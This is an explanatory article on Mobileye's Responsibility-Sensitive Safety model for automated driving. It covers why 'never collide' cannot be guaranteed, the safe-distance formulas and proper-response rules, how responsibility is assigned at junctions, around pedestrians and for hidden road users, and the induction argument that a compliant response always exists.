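# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: replacing "never collide" with a duty that a self-driving car can always meet

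## Why can no driving system promise never to be in a collision?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of safe driving for automated vehicles. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua wrote it at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology that Shashua co-founded. They published it in 2017 and revised it in 2018. The model has formulas for how much room a car must leave around itself and rules for what it must do when it loses that room. The researchers prove that a car that follows the model will not cause a crash.

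In October 2017, soon after Intel had bought Mobileye, *Intel Unveils Model for Safe Driverless Cars* (Baumer and Saddan, 2017) reported the launch of RSS as a plan for a vehicle "that won't cause accidents". A car that never causes an accident can still be in one, and RSS rests on that difference. The model is in commercial use. Mobileye writes in its annual report for 2025 that RSS constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, its hands-off driver-assistance system. The company had delivered more than 350,000 SuperVision units by the end of that year.

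### Specification, policy and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) names three things needed, besides the system itself, to prove that a system is safe. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects of the system are acceptable. A world model describes how the surroundings behave and how they react to what the system does. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof (or at least a bound on the probability of failure) that other people can audit.

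A self-driving car's driving policy is the part of the system that chooses the car's next action, such as braking, holding speed or moving left, based on what the car has sensed. The car whose policy is being examined is called the ego vehicle.

The most obvious specification for a self-driving car is "never collide". "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" makes this precise by calling an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, whatever other road users do. The paper then uses a single picture to argue that no car can achieve this.

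Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a motorway, with cars ahead, behind and on both sides, and the driver on the left swerves right. The ego vehicle cannot move right, because there is a car there. It can brake, but the car behind may be too close, and the swerving driver may brake as well. It can accelerate, but the car ahead may be too close, and the swerving driver may accelerate as well. Whatever the ego vehicle does, the surrounding cars can move in a way that leads to a crash. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an independent introduction to the model for logicians and software scientists, Hasuo (2022) uses the same example to conclude that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about the other vehicles.

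A car can be in a collision even when it is standing still. In January 2025 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco stopped in a queue, in the middle lane of three, and another car stopped behind it. An SUV then came up at extreme speed and hit the car behind, which hit the Waymo. This account comes from Waymo's own report to the federal regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The crash killed one person and injured seven, according to the fire department's count in NBC Bay Area. Shaban reported for the same station that, according to federal records, this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and that nobody was blaming the Waymo. It is hard to say how a better driving policy could have avoided the collision, except by keeping the car out of the queue.

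According to the RSS paper, forbidding the ego vehicle from getting into such positions would amount to keeping it in the car park, because every highway with more than two lanes leads to them. Even a parked car can be in a collision, since another vehicle can hit it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives the similar example of a robot that has stopped in a corner, which remains free of collisions only as long as other vehicles do not drive into it.

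If every vehicle stands still, none of them will collide. *Rules of the Road* (2020), which proves safety for a traffic protocol on a grid, acknowledges that a safety proof alone is a poor argument for a protocol, since one that stopped all the vehicles forever would also be safe. A specification can therefore fail by requiring absolute safety, which no car can meet, or by allowing a policy of permanent standstill, which nobody would buy.

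### Why an impossible requirement is no use to a verifier

A set of constraints is feasible if at least one available action satisfies it. For a specification that covers a whole drive, the test is whether some policy can satisfy it against everything the surroundings might do. Written out, with π for a policy and *E* for the set of behaviours that the world model allows to other road users, absolute safety asks for this:

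$$\exists\, \pi \;\; \forall\, e \in E: \quad \text{no collision occurs when } \pi \text{ drives among } e.$$

If *E* contains everything that cars can physically do, no such π exists. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014), a paper on robot control, distinguishes unsatisfiable specifications, which the robot cannot achieve in any environment, from unrealizable ones, which some permitted environment can prevent it from achieving. "Never collide" is satisfiable, since many journeys end without a collision, but it is unrealizable because other cars can make a collision unavoidable.

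A verifier that checks whether a car can ever be in a collision would fail a policy that leaves generous gaps and slows down near schools, because a neighbour can always swerve into the ego vehicle. It would also fail a policy that tailgates and changes lane without looking. Since every possible policy fails, the result does not help anyone decide which car to let on the road. Using the constraint to filter the car's actions does not help either. In the middle lane the filter would reject every action, including braking, and so provide no basis for choosing braking over accelerating. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this lesson in their own framework, where it should be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely.

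This argument rules out only a requirement that must hold in every possible situation. A limit on the collision rate would still be possible, because collisions per million miles do distinguish a tailgater from a careful driver. But calculating that rate in advance requires a world model that includes how likely human drivers are to swerve, brake or run a light, and Mobileye, in its published safety methodology, calls the prediction of human behaviour "unwieldy". The alternative is to measure the rate by driving, which takes a great many miles.

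Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, describe two ways to repair an infeasible specification. Their example is an arbiter that shares one resource between two computer processes. It must eventually grant every request, but it may grant nothing while an external signal is off. If the signal stays off forever, the arbiter must break one of these rules, so no design meets the specification. The engineer can strengthen the assumptions about the environment by supposing that the signal keeps coming back on, or weaken the guarantee so that the arbiter need not grant a request until the signal is on. Kress-Gazit and Torfah justify the first repair by saying that a signal that stays off forever is not necessarily realistic.

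RSS uses both. It shrinks *E* with behavioural assumptions, which are bounds on what other road users are expected to do. Under these assumptions, for instance, the car in front may brake hard, but no harder than a stated limit. Hasuo's example of behaviour outside the bounds is a car that a comet brings to a sudden halt. RSS also changes what the car is required to do when somebody exceeds the bounds, dropping the "no collision" requirement altogether.

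### What the car promises instead

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety instead requires that the ego vehicle never cause a collision and that it carry out the proper response whenever a situation becomes dangerous. A situation is dangerous when the car is too close to another road user both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response is a defined set of limits on the car's acceleration. In the simplest case, a car that has come too close to the one in front must brake at a set rate or harder after a short response time. A car that always keeps to the proper response is called compliant.

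Before RSS existed, the 2016 ground-robot paper had similarly defined its robot as safe, intuitively, if no collision can happen in which the robot is to blame. Such a definition needs an account of blame that a machine can check, and the RSS paper aims to provide one for roads. It starts from five informal rules, given here in the wording that Hasuo and Mobileye use, with Mobileye's explanations shortened.

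1. Don't hit the car in front of you. Learner drivers get the two-second rule for this. The automated car calculates a minimum gap, and when the gap is smaller than that, it brakes until it has restored the distance or come to a stop.
2. Don't cut in recklessly. This is the sideways counterpart: the car keeps a safe lateral distance and can recognise when someone else is drifting across it.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. If another driver runs the junction, the ego vehicle has to yield, even though the priority was its own.
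4. Be cautious in areas with limited visibility. Outside a school at drop-off time, a child may step out from behind a car without knowing that the approaching driver cannot see them.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must. When an object suddenly appears in its path, the car should veer into the next lane, over the line if necessary, provided that it hits nobody there.

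Hasuo points out that someone still has to turn each principle into exact mathematical conditions for each kind of road scene. He also notes that the principles work like a contract, binding the ego vehicle and setting out what it may assume about everyone else. If all parties keep the contract, there are no collisions. The RSS paper proves this within its model and calls the result "utopia". Hasuo thinks it unrealistic to expect this on actual roads, because other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may not follow the rules. The passenger is therefore promised no crash only if the others stay within the assumptions and respond properly. Otherwise, there may be a crash even though the ego vehicle has met its specification.

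In *Implementing the RSS Model*, Mobileye writes that a car under RSS will never initiate a dangerous situation and so will never cause an accident. The company also believes that such cars would be responsible for accidents at a rate 1,000 times better than human-driven ones. That figure is a forecast, and it covers only accidents for which the car is responsible, not all the accidents it will be in. A proof can show that a compliant car never causes an accident as the model defines "cause", but it can't show that this definition matches what a court or a bereaved family would mean by the word.

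### Three aims

The 2018 version presents RSS as a formal interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others, and sets three aims for such an interpretation.

It should be sound, which means that it agrees with how people interpret the duty and that universal compliance would bring accidents to zero.

A definition of safe driving should also be useful, meaning that a car following it can drive with some agility, since an overly defensive car confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. The paper gives an example of a rule that fails this requirement: a car may change lanes only if the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust their motion at all. In most countries, this rule would leave the car waiting beside a busy lane almost indefinitely.

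The last aim is that the interpretation be efficiently verifiable, which is described in the RSS paper as the least obvious of the three. Many sensible-looking rules have butterfly effects, the paper's term for cases where an innocent action now leads, much later, to an accident that is the car's own fault. To check such a rule, a verifier would have to follow every chain of events into the future. The RSS definitions avoid this by allowing a proof by induction: if the situation is safe now and the car responds properly whenever the situation becomes unsafe, the car never causes a crash later. Hasuo explains that this reduces future safety to a condition the car can check from current positions and speeds.

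Soundness and usefulness conflict, because a car that assumes the worst of everybody will rarely underestimate a danger but will hardly move. Mobileye describes a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike could ride out at any moment. The safest policy would be to drive at a crawl, but no human driver does this, because society accepts some "reasonable risk" to keep traffic moving. RSS leaves open how much risk is reasonable and expresses it as numbers that a regulator can set.

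### Decisions, perception and broken parts

A self-driving car can crash for reasons unrelated to its decisions, such as a burst brake line or a frozen computer. The industry standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is protection against faults in a car's electronics and software. RSS addresses the safety of decisions, meaning whether the policy chooses an acceptable action when the car works and its picture of the road is correct.

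A system can also miss a pedestrian when its hardware is working perfectly. Mobileye separates such errors of perception from errors of policy because perception can be checked against facts. Two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, so an engineer can count the system's mistakes. But they may disagree on whether the ego vehicle should yield at a junction, without either being plainly wrong, so an engineer can't count errors of policy until someone defines them.

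This division between perception and driving policy explains why Mobileye sets a different target for each. For perception, the company wants the longest possible average time between failures, and it uses separate camera and radar-lidar subsystems so that both would have to miss an object at once. For the driving policy, the target is zero failures. A target of zero makes sense only for something that can be defined and proved, and it covers only the policy, so a compliant car can still run over a cyclist it fails to see.

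Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who helped develop the model, later set a more modest requirement for the car as a whole. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), they require that the complete system fail no more often than human drivers do. They add that this is not enough, partly because human statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so the system must also eliminate unreasonable risk, and the provider must be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

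## What counts as danger and as a proper response?

The duty to respond properly begins when the ego vehicle has come too close to another road user. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a formula for how close is too close and adapts it to other directions of travel, other kinds of road and pedestrians. The 2018 version is the standard text, and it differs in several places from the 2017 versions. It sets out what each party must do before a crash, while the earliest version mainly set out whom to blame afterward.

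### The gap to the car in front

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car in the same lane, and the driver in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, at a rate of $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. During its response time, ρ, the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until it stops. The gap is safe if the ego vehicle would still not hit the car in front.

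The rate $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is a minimum because the rear car may brake harder. Hasuo describes this rate as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the proper response is gentler than an emergency stop.

To turn this into a distance, let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. During the response time the rear car covers a distance $d_\rho = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max,\text{accel}}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_\rho = v_r + \rho\,a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. A car that brakes from speed $v$ at a constant rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, which gives the rest of the rear car's journey and the whole of the front car's. The safe distance is the difference between the two journeys:

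$$d_{\min} = \left[\, d_\rho + \frac{v_\rho^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}} \,\right]_+$$

The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero. The result is negative when the front car is much faster than the rear one.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, but Hasuo proves that this is enough to rule out an earlier collision, by looking at which car is faster at each moment. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard the whole time, while the rear car first accelerates and then brakes more gently. The front car therefore loses speed faster than the rear car for as long as the front car is moving. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car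 stops, and if the cars are apart at both of those moments, they are also apart in between.

This argument works only if $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is smaller than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. For example, if a rear car brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² and a front car brakes from 10 m/s at 2 m/s², each needs 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero when the response time is ignored. But the rear car gains 8.3 m on the front car before their speeds are equal, so it would hit the front car if the initial gap were smaller than that.

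Hasuo quotes example values from a calibration study: a response time of 0.3 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car covers 6.1 m before it brakes and 53.0 m while braking, and the front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is about 34 m, or 1.7 seconds of travel. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) it is about 70 m, or 2.3 seconds, because braking distances grow with the square of the speed. The two-second gap taught to learner drivers would therefore be slightly longer than necessary at 20 m/s and too short at 30 m/s.

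A slower reaction requires a much longer gap. With a response time of 1 s, the pair at 20 m/s needs about 56 m. Of the extra 22 m, 15 m is distance the rear car travels before it starts to brake, and 7 m comes from the higher speed at which it then brakes.

In the earliest version of the paper, both cars brake at the same maximum rate. If that rate were 8 m/s², the pair at 20 m/s would need less than 8 m between them, plus an allowance for their length. Most of the 34 m is needed because the ego vehicle brakes only half as hard as the car in front.

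Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the rules to 37 types of crash defined by the American road-safety regulator. Together these make up about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles, although Mobileye leaves out single-party crashes, such as a loss of control. The company says the advantage of assuming the worst is that the self-driving car does not have to guess what other drivers intend.

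### Oncoming cars and cars alongside

When two cars are driving towards each other, neither makes room for the other by moving on, so their stopping distances add up. Each may accelerate during the response time and must then brake to a stop. The car on the wrong side of the road must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder. The car in its own lane may use a gentler minimum, $a_{\min,\text{brake,correct}}$, since the other car is the one out of place. Let $v_1$ be the speed of the car in its own lane and $v_2$ the speed of the other car. Write $S(v, b)$ for the distance that a car covers if it starts at speed $v$, accelerates as hard as the limit allows for the whole response time and then brakes to a stop at rate $b$. This is the rear car's journey from the first formula. The safe distance is then

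$$d_{\min} = S(v_1,\; a_{\min,\text{brake,correct}}) + S(v_2,\; a_{\min,\text{brake}}).$$

With the same example values, and an illustrative braking rate of 3 m/s² for the car in its own lane, two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need a gap of 136 m, four times what they would need if one were following the other.

The lateral rule follows the same pattern. During the response time, each car may steer towards the other with a lateral acceleration of up to $a^{\text{lat}}_{\max,\text{accel}}$. Each must then brake laterally, which means slowing its sideways movement, at $a^{\text{lat}}_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until that movement has stopped. Suppose that car 1 is on the left and that movement to the right counts as positive. With $a$ for the lateral acceleration limit and $b$ for the lateral braking rate, the two cars move sideways in the worst case by

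$$s_1 = \rho v_1 + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_1 + a\rho)^2}{2b}, \qquad s_2 = \rho v_2 - \frac{a\rho^2}{2} - \frac{(v_2 - a\rho)^2}{2b}.$$

The safe lateral distance is the amount by which these movements bring the cars together, plus a margin μ:

$$d_{\min} = \mu + [\, s_1 - s_2 \,]_+ .$$

The margin μ is there because no car drives in a perfectly straight line. For the same reason, the rules for lateral braking use a "μ-lateral-velocity", which ignores small wobbles. A car that sways slightly within its lane therefore counts as having no lateral speed.

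If both lateral rates are 1 m/s² and the response time is 0.3 s, for example, two cars driving straight ahead need 18 cm plus μ between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.28 m plus μ. The distances apply to the outermost points of a vehicle, including a trailer or an open door.

### Which car must brake

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because the cars can't collide otherwise. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are not in danger if the sideways gap is safe, and neither are cars in a queue if the lengthwise gap is safe.

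The danger threshold time is the last safe moment before both distances become too short. The 2017 version of the paper called it the "blame time." Under the 2018 definition, it is strictly the first dangerous moment, but this makes no practical difference because cars move continuously.

The proper response depends on which gap between the cars was still safe just before the threshold. If it was the lengthwise gap, the cars got into danger by closing up lengthwise, so the remedy is to brake. If it was the sideways gap, they got into danger by moving together sideways, so the remedy is to stop that sideways movement.

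| Gap that was still safe just before the threshold | What each car must do once the response time is over |
|---|---|
| Lengthwise, cars driving the same way | The rear car brakes at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder. The front car may brake too, but no harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. |
| Lengthwise, cars driving towards each other | Both brake to a stop: the car in its own lane at $a_{\min,\text{brake,correct}}$ or harder, and the other at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder. |
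| Sideways | Both brake laterally at $a^{\text{lat}}_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until they have no lateral speed. After that, neither may move towards the other. |

During the response time, a car may move in any way within the acceleration limits. The response works because the safe distance is calculated from these same limits, so the threshold is the last point from which braking in this way still prevents a crash.

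Mobileye illustrates the rule with a driver who overtakes on a two-way road. If she pulls out while the oncoming car is still far off, the sideways gap becomes unsafe first, which is not yet dangerous. If she then stays out too long, the lengthwise gap becomes unsafe as well, and both cars must brake to a stop. If neither brakes, both are responsible for the crash. But if she pulls out when the oncoming car is already too near, the sideways gap is the last to become unsafe, and she must stop moving sideways. The oncoming car has already met its sideways duty by driving straight, so she is responsible for any crash.

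The same applies to a lane change on a motorway. A driver who moves into a lane with a safe distance behind her has done nothing dangerous, and if the car behind later comes too close, it must brake. If she moves in without that distance, she must brake laterally.

A car is responsible for a collision if it departed from the proper response at any time between the threshold and the impact, so both cars can be responsible. Many cars can physically exceed the limits in the formulas. A driver who brakes harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ with another car dangerously close behind is therefore responsible for the resulting collision, even though the other car ran into hers.

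The earliest version handled lane changes differently, by assigning blame after a crash. If one car had cut in at an unsafe distance, both were to blame, except that a car was excused if it was not moving sideways significantly faster than the other, was close to the centre of the lane, and was clearly closer to it than the other car. The proper response is more useful to a driving policy because it also specifies what each driver should do in the seconds before a crash.

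### Making up for other people's mistakes

When a car cuts in at an unsafe distance, the rules in the table require only that car to respond, and only by braking its sideways movement. The car behind could continue at full speed and hit it from behind without breaking any of them.

One of the 2017 versions closes this gap with a clause called "minimal evasive effort". If the intruder does not respond properly and ends up in front of the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake,evasive}}$ or harder once the response time has passed after the cut-in, even though it did not cause the danger. Mobileye describes this braking as moderate and says that it keeps dangerous situations from lasting long. The clause also applies when another car is too close behind. The car in front remains free to brake, but it must stop any sideways movement and keep its lateral position in case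 the car behind brakes too weakly.

The 2018 version also makes the fifth informal rule binding, so a car that can safely swerve to avoid a collision must do so. This duty depends on how much room the car has at the time, whereas the "minimal" effort was a fixed amount of braking. A driver who could have steered clear of an intruder but didn't has failed to respond properly, and now shares responsibility with the intruder.

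### Junctions and right of way

All of this assumes that the two cars share a road, so that "in front" and "beside" mean the same for both. That assumption fails at junctions. For example, at a T-junction where the side road has a stop sign, a car approaching the sign is moving sideways at speed relative to the main road, so it appears to be at an unsafe lateral distance. A driver on the main road would have to slow down for every car that came up to the stop sign.

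Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define the lengthwise safe distance afresh for two routes that cross or merge. Of the two cars, the one nearer to the crossing counts as in front. The distance is safe if any of three conditions holds, and each has its own response for the case where the situation then turns dangerous:

- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route, even if it accelerates during its response time. If danger follows, this car must brake and the car with priority drives on as normal.
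- The car in front could brake as hard as is reasonable, and the other could still stop behind it. If danger follows, the car behind must brake, even if it has priority.
- The two cars cannot reach the same spot at the same time. To check this, one works out the range of times at which each car could arrive at every point that both might cross, and the ranges must not overlap. If danger follows, both cars must brake lengthwise and sideways once the response time is over.

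The last condition covers awkward cases, such as a car that stops at a stop sign and then slides slowly into the junction. If the lateral distance was still safe just before the threshold, the lateral rule applies instead, as on an ordinary road.

Under RSS, a green light only gives a route priority over routes with a red light. A driver with a green light must still stop for a car stuck in the middle of the crossing if there is room to do so, which is how RSS formalizes the principle that "right of way is given, not taken". A simpler rule that always blamed whoever had the red light would let the driver hit the stuck car. When the ego vehicle can't tell which route another car will take, it has to check all of them.

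Mobileye gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. If the turning car entered the oncoming lane early enough for the oncoming driver to stop, and that driver did not, the oncoming driver is responsible despite having priority. If it entered too late for the oncoming driver to stop, the turning car is responsible.

Mobileye admits that this can look wrong. When the car with priority had time to stop, it may bear all the blame under the model, whereas most people would also partly blame the driver who pulled out. Mobileye answers that the automated car is never cleared under the model where people would condemn it, and that an automated car with priority will never insist on taking it. But this answer applies only when the automated car has priority. If the automated car pulls out and a distracted driver with priority runs into it, the automated car bears no blame under the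 rule, even though, by Mobileye's own account, people would often partly blame it. The rule does keep cars from waiting endlessly at busy junctions, but that does not justify how it assigns blame.

### Car parks and pedestrians

The junction rules apply to a wide roundabout without marked lanes because it still has routes. A car park may have no routes, so there Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare whole future paths instead of lengthwise and sideways gaps. A car drives in a circle when its steering wheel is held in one position. They assume that a driver can change the curvature of that circle only at a limited rate during the response time, and that the car then stays on the resulting circle while it brakes. The paths it might take before it stops form a fan of arcs.

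The distance between two cars is safe if both could brake without their fans of possible paths meeting. It is also safe if the fans would stay apart when one car brakes and the other drives on, but would meet if the cars swapped roles. If danger arises in this second case, the car that must give way brakes and the other carries on until the first has stopped. In every other case, both must brake. Once both cars have stopped, either may drive off if it heads away from the other.

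The same rules apply to pedestrians, with slower speeds and routes of their own. A pedestrian's route is obvious on a zebra crossing but not in a residential street, so RSS treats a pedestrian standing still there as if she could start walking in any direction. With a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s², she could cover 25 cm while reacting and another 25 cm while stopping. The car must therefore be able to stay at least 50 cm away from her.

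Priority depends on the street. In a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must yield. On a fast road with a pavement, drivers need not worry that a pedestrian will suddenly run out. At a crossing with lights, priority changes with the signal. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light, a car at a safe distance must brake, but a car that is closer than that is not responsible if it hits her.

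For a pedestrian already running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a safe distance of roughly 15 m, a figure Mobileye repeats. The paper says this follows from the same values that give 50 cm for somebody standing still, but the same calculation gives only about 5 m for the runner. The discrepancy doesn't affect the principle that a car may not enter the runner's path at less than the safe distance, and that she is responsible if the car entered from further away and she ran into it without stopping.

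The earliest version was much harsher on drivers. The car was to blame for hitting a pedestrian unless the car was standing still, the pedestrian was running faster than a set limit, or the pedestrian ran into the side of a car that was hardly moving sideways.

### Road users the car cannot see

Suppose the ego vehicle is pulling out of a car park into a narrow street with a speed limit of 30 km/h, and a building blocks the view to the left. If the ego vehicle must allow for a hidden car coming at any speed, it can never pull out, because some speed will always make the gap unsafe. A human driver edges forward until she can see, assuming that nobody is coming at 150 km/h.

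Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write this assumption into the rules as a maximum speed for a hidden car. In the narrow street it might be 60 km/h, twice the legal limit. The ego vehicle must approach slowly enough to be safe from any hidden car doing 60 km/h or less. The ordinary rules apply from the exposure time, the first moment at which nothing blocks the view between the two cars.

In the 2017 version, a driver who came out of hiding faster than the limit was solely responsible for the crash. In the 2018 version, exceeding the limit creates an "unreasonable situation". The self-driving car may assume that no such situation will arise, and it must not create one for others when it is the one hidden. The limits cover lengthwise and sideways speed and depend on the place, the layout and who has priority. For example, a car passing a parked bus may assume that nobody will shoot out sideways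 from in front of the bus, so it need not slow down much.

The hardest case is a child who runs out from between parked cars. The paper supposes that the camera first sees the child when the car is less than 30 cm from the child's path. A car moving at 1 m/s needs more than 40 cm to stop, so a compliant car would have to pass parked vehicles at less than walking pace, even from 5 m to the side. The paper derives this from its figure of 15 m for a running pedestrian. With the corrected figure of about 5 m, the conclusion still holds, but only barely for a car 5 m to the side. Nobody drives this slowly past parked vehicles, and the paper calls such driving too defensive.

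Their solution in 2017 was to compare speeds. The car is not responsible if it meets two conditions. After the exposure time it must not accelerate, and once the response time is over it must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder. Its average speed between exposure and collision must also be lower than the child's. From this they derive the highest constant speed at which a car can pass at a lateral distance $x$ from the hiding place and be sure that it will not be responsible:

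$$v_{\max}(x) = a_{\min,\text{brake}}\left(-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{2x}{a_{\min,\text{brake}}}}\right)$$

With a response time of 0.3 s and braking at 4 m/s², this comes to about 7 km/h at 1 m from the parked cars, 11 km/h at 2 m and 19 km/h at 5 m. The researchers argue that at these speeds, either the collision will be too slow to be severe, or the child will be moving much faster than the car and so be, by common sense, at fault.

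The 2018 version handles the case of the child like that of the parked bus, and lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in. How slowly a compliant car must pass a row of parked cars then depends on the sideways speed the rules allow for someone hidden behind them. If that limit is close to zero, the car has hardly any duty to slow down for a child it cannot yet see. The 2017 formula was more explicit about this.

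A moving car can also hide things. Suppose that the ego vehicle is following another car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a third, which has stopped in the lane. The ego vehicle could protect itself by always leaving room for a stopped car ahead of the one it is following. At 30 m/s, even with very hard braking at 10 m/s² and no delay, that would take 45 m, and the researchers reject it because drivers on a highway commonly keep much less. (With the example values that Hasuo quotes, the ego vehicle would need 70 m at that speed anyway, so how defensive a rule looks depends heavily on the parameters.)

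The 2018 version instead allows the ego vehicle to assume that the driver in front is responding properly to whatever is ahead of him. If he had kept a safe distance, he could have stopped behind the third car, and the ego vehicle could have stopped behind him. When the assumption is false, the ego vehicle must respond from the moment it sees the stopped third car, and must swerve if it can. A car alongside may prevent this, in which case the ego vehicle will hit the stopped car from behind. The ego vehicle is not responsible, because it was entitled to its assumption. The driver who swerved away kept too little distance, but he was not part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident may have no clear culprit.

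## Why does a compliant response always exist, and on what conditions?

A duty to respond properly makes sense only if the car always has an action that fulfils it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it always does. They prove by induction that a car which responds properly will not run into a reasonable driver in front, and then show that its duties to several neighbouring cars do not contradict one another. A duty to "never collide" does not meet the same condition, because the surrounding cars can make a collision unavoidable.

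### One car behind another

A proof by induction shows that something is true at the start and that, if it is true at one moment, it is true at the next. Suppose again that the ego vehicle is following one other car and both are travelling at 20 m/s. With the example values Hasuo quotes, the safe distance is about 34 m.

The ego vehicle starts at a safe distance or at a standstill. While the distance stays safe, it may do anything, including speed up. The danger threshold time is the moment the gap shrinks to the safe distance. From then, the ego vehicle can accelerate for 0.3 s and then brake at 4 m/s² until it stops without touching the car in front, provided that the driver in front brakes no harder than 8 m/s². The safe distance is defined to guarantee this, so there is no collision while the danger lasts.

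The danger ends if the gap becomes safe again, for instance because the driver in front speeds up. The ego vehicle is then as free to move as it was at the start. Otherwise it brakes to a standstill and waits until the gap is safe. For two stationary cars the safe distance is only 13.5 cm, the distance the ego vehicle could cover by lurching forward for 0.3 s and then braking to a stop. In both cases the argument starts again from a safe state.

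According to Hasuo, at every moment a compliant car is either at a safe distance from the car in front or carrying out a proper response that it began while the distance was still safe. It may therefore spend several seconds too close. The car must start responding in time, because braking at 4 m/s² does not by itself prevent a collision. If the ego vehicle ignores the threshold and starts to respond only when the gap has shrunk to 20 m, it will hit a car that brakes hard in front of it.

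The argument also requires speeds to change gradually. The gap then reaches the safe distance before falling below it, so the ego vehicle begins its response with exactly the room it needs. If a comet stopped the front car dead, as in Hasuo's example, the safe distance would jump from 34 m to 59 m. An ego vehicle 40 m behind would go from safe to much too close without passing the threshold at which it should respond. A computer that checks the gap ten times a second will also detect the threshold slightly late, so the response time has to include that delay.

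### Why a check of the present covers the future

Many sensible-looking rules do not allow this kind of proof. Suppose the rule were to stay at least 5 m behind the car in front. A car following at 5 m and 30 m/s obeys the rule but may already be unable to keep obeying it. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes just as hard 0.3 s later, the ego vehicle needs 9 m more road to stop, so it crashes a little over two seconds after the front car starts braking.

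Verifying the 5 m rule would require searching possible futures for such traps, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how fast such a search grows. If a car can choose among ten lengthwise and ten sideways accelerations, it has 100 options at each decision and $100^T$ possible sequences of $T$ decisions. In their example of a butterfly effect, an action leads to an accident ten minutes later. A car that makes a decision every 0.1 s makes 6,000 decisions in ten minutes, which gives $10^{12{,}000}$ possible sequences, not counting what the other cars might do.

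Under RSS, a verifier does not have to search possible futures. The safe distance already allows for the worst that can happen until the ego vehicle has stopped, and the vehicle can safely start again from a standstill. The verifier therefore needs only the current speeds and positions and, if there is danger, when it began and which gap was still safe until then.

The computation also stays small when there are many cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare the ego vehicle with each neighbour separately, without working out how the neighbours will affect one another, so ten neighbours require ten checks. They describe this as a "star-shape" calculation, with the ego vehicle in the centre and a line to each of the others. The ego vehicle must then keep within all the resulting limits at once, and it is not obvious that it can.

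### Neighbours on every side

Suppose that the ego vehicle is in a queue and is too close both to the car in front and to the car behind. It must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder so as not to hit the car in front. It must also brake no harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, since the driver behind has kept a distance that protects him only up to that rate. Its braking rate $b$ therefore has to satisfy

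$$a_{\min,\text{brake}} \;\le\; b \;\le\; a_{\max,\text{brake}} .$$

With the example values, the car can brake at any rate from 4 to 8 m/s². This range exists only because $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is the smaller of the two limits. If a regulator required at least 8 m/s² of the car behind and allowed no more than 6 m/s² to the car in front, a car between two others would have to break one of the rules. If the two limits were equal, the car would have to brake at one exact rate, which no real brake could manage. The safe-distance formula depends on the same inequality, so setting the parameters the wrong way round would break both parts of the proof.

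Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameters for different kinds of driver, and suggest a higher $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ for a robotic car because it can brake more effectively than a typical human. But the robotic car's minimum must stay below the maximum braking that the human behind it expects. If its minimum were 9 m/s² and the drivers behind it allowed for no more than 8 m/s², it would have no compliant response in a queue. The paper also allows different values for wet or icy roads, and if the maximum is lowered for ice, the minimum must stay below it.

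Suppose that cars close in on the ego vehicle from the left and from the right. A rule to move away from any car that is too close would require the ego vehicle to go right and left at once. To avoid such conflicts, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the proper response relative to the ego vehicle's own route, never relative to other vehicles, so "brake" means the same thing however many cars are nearby.

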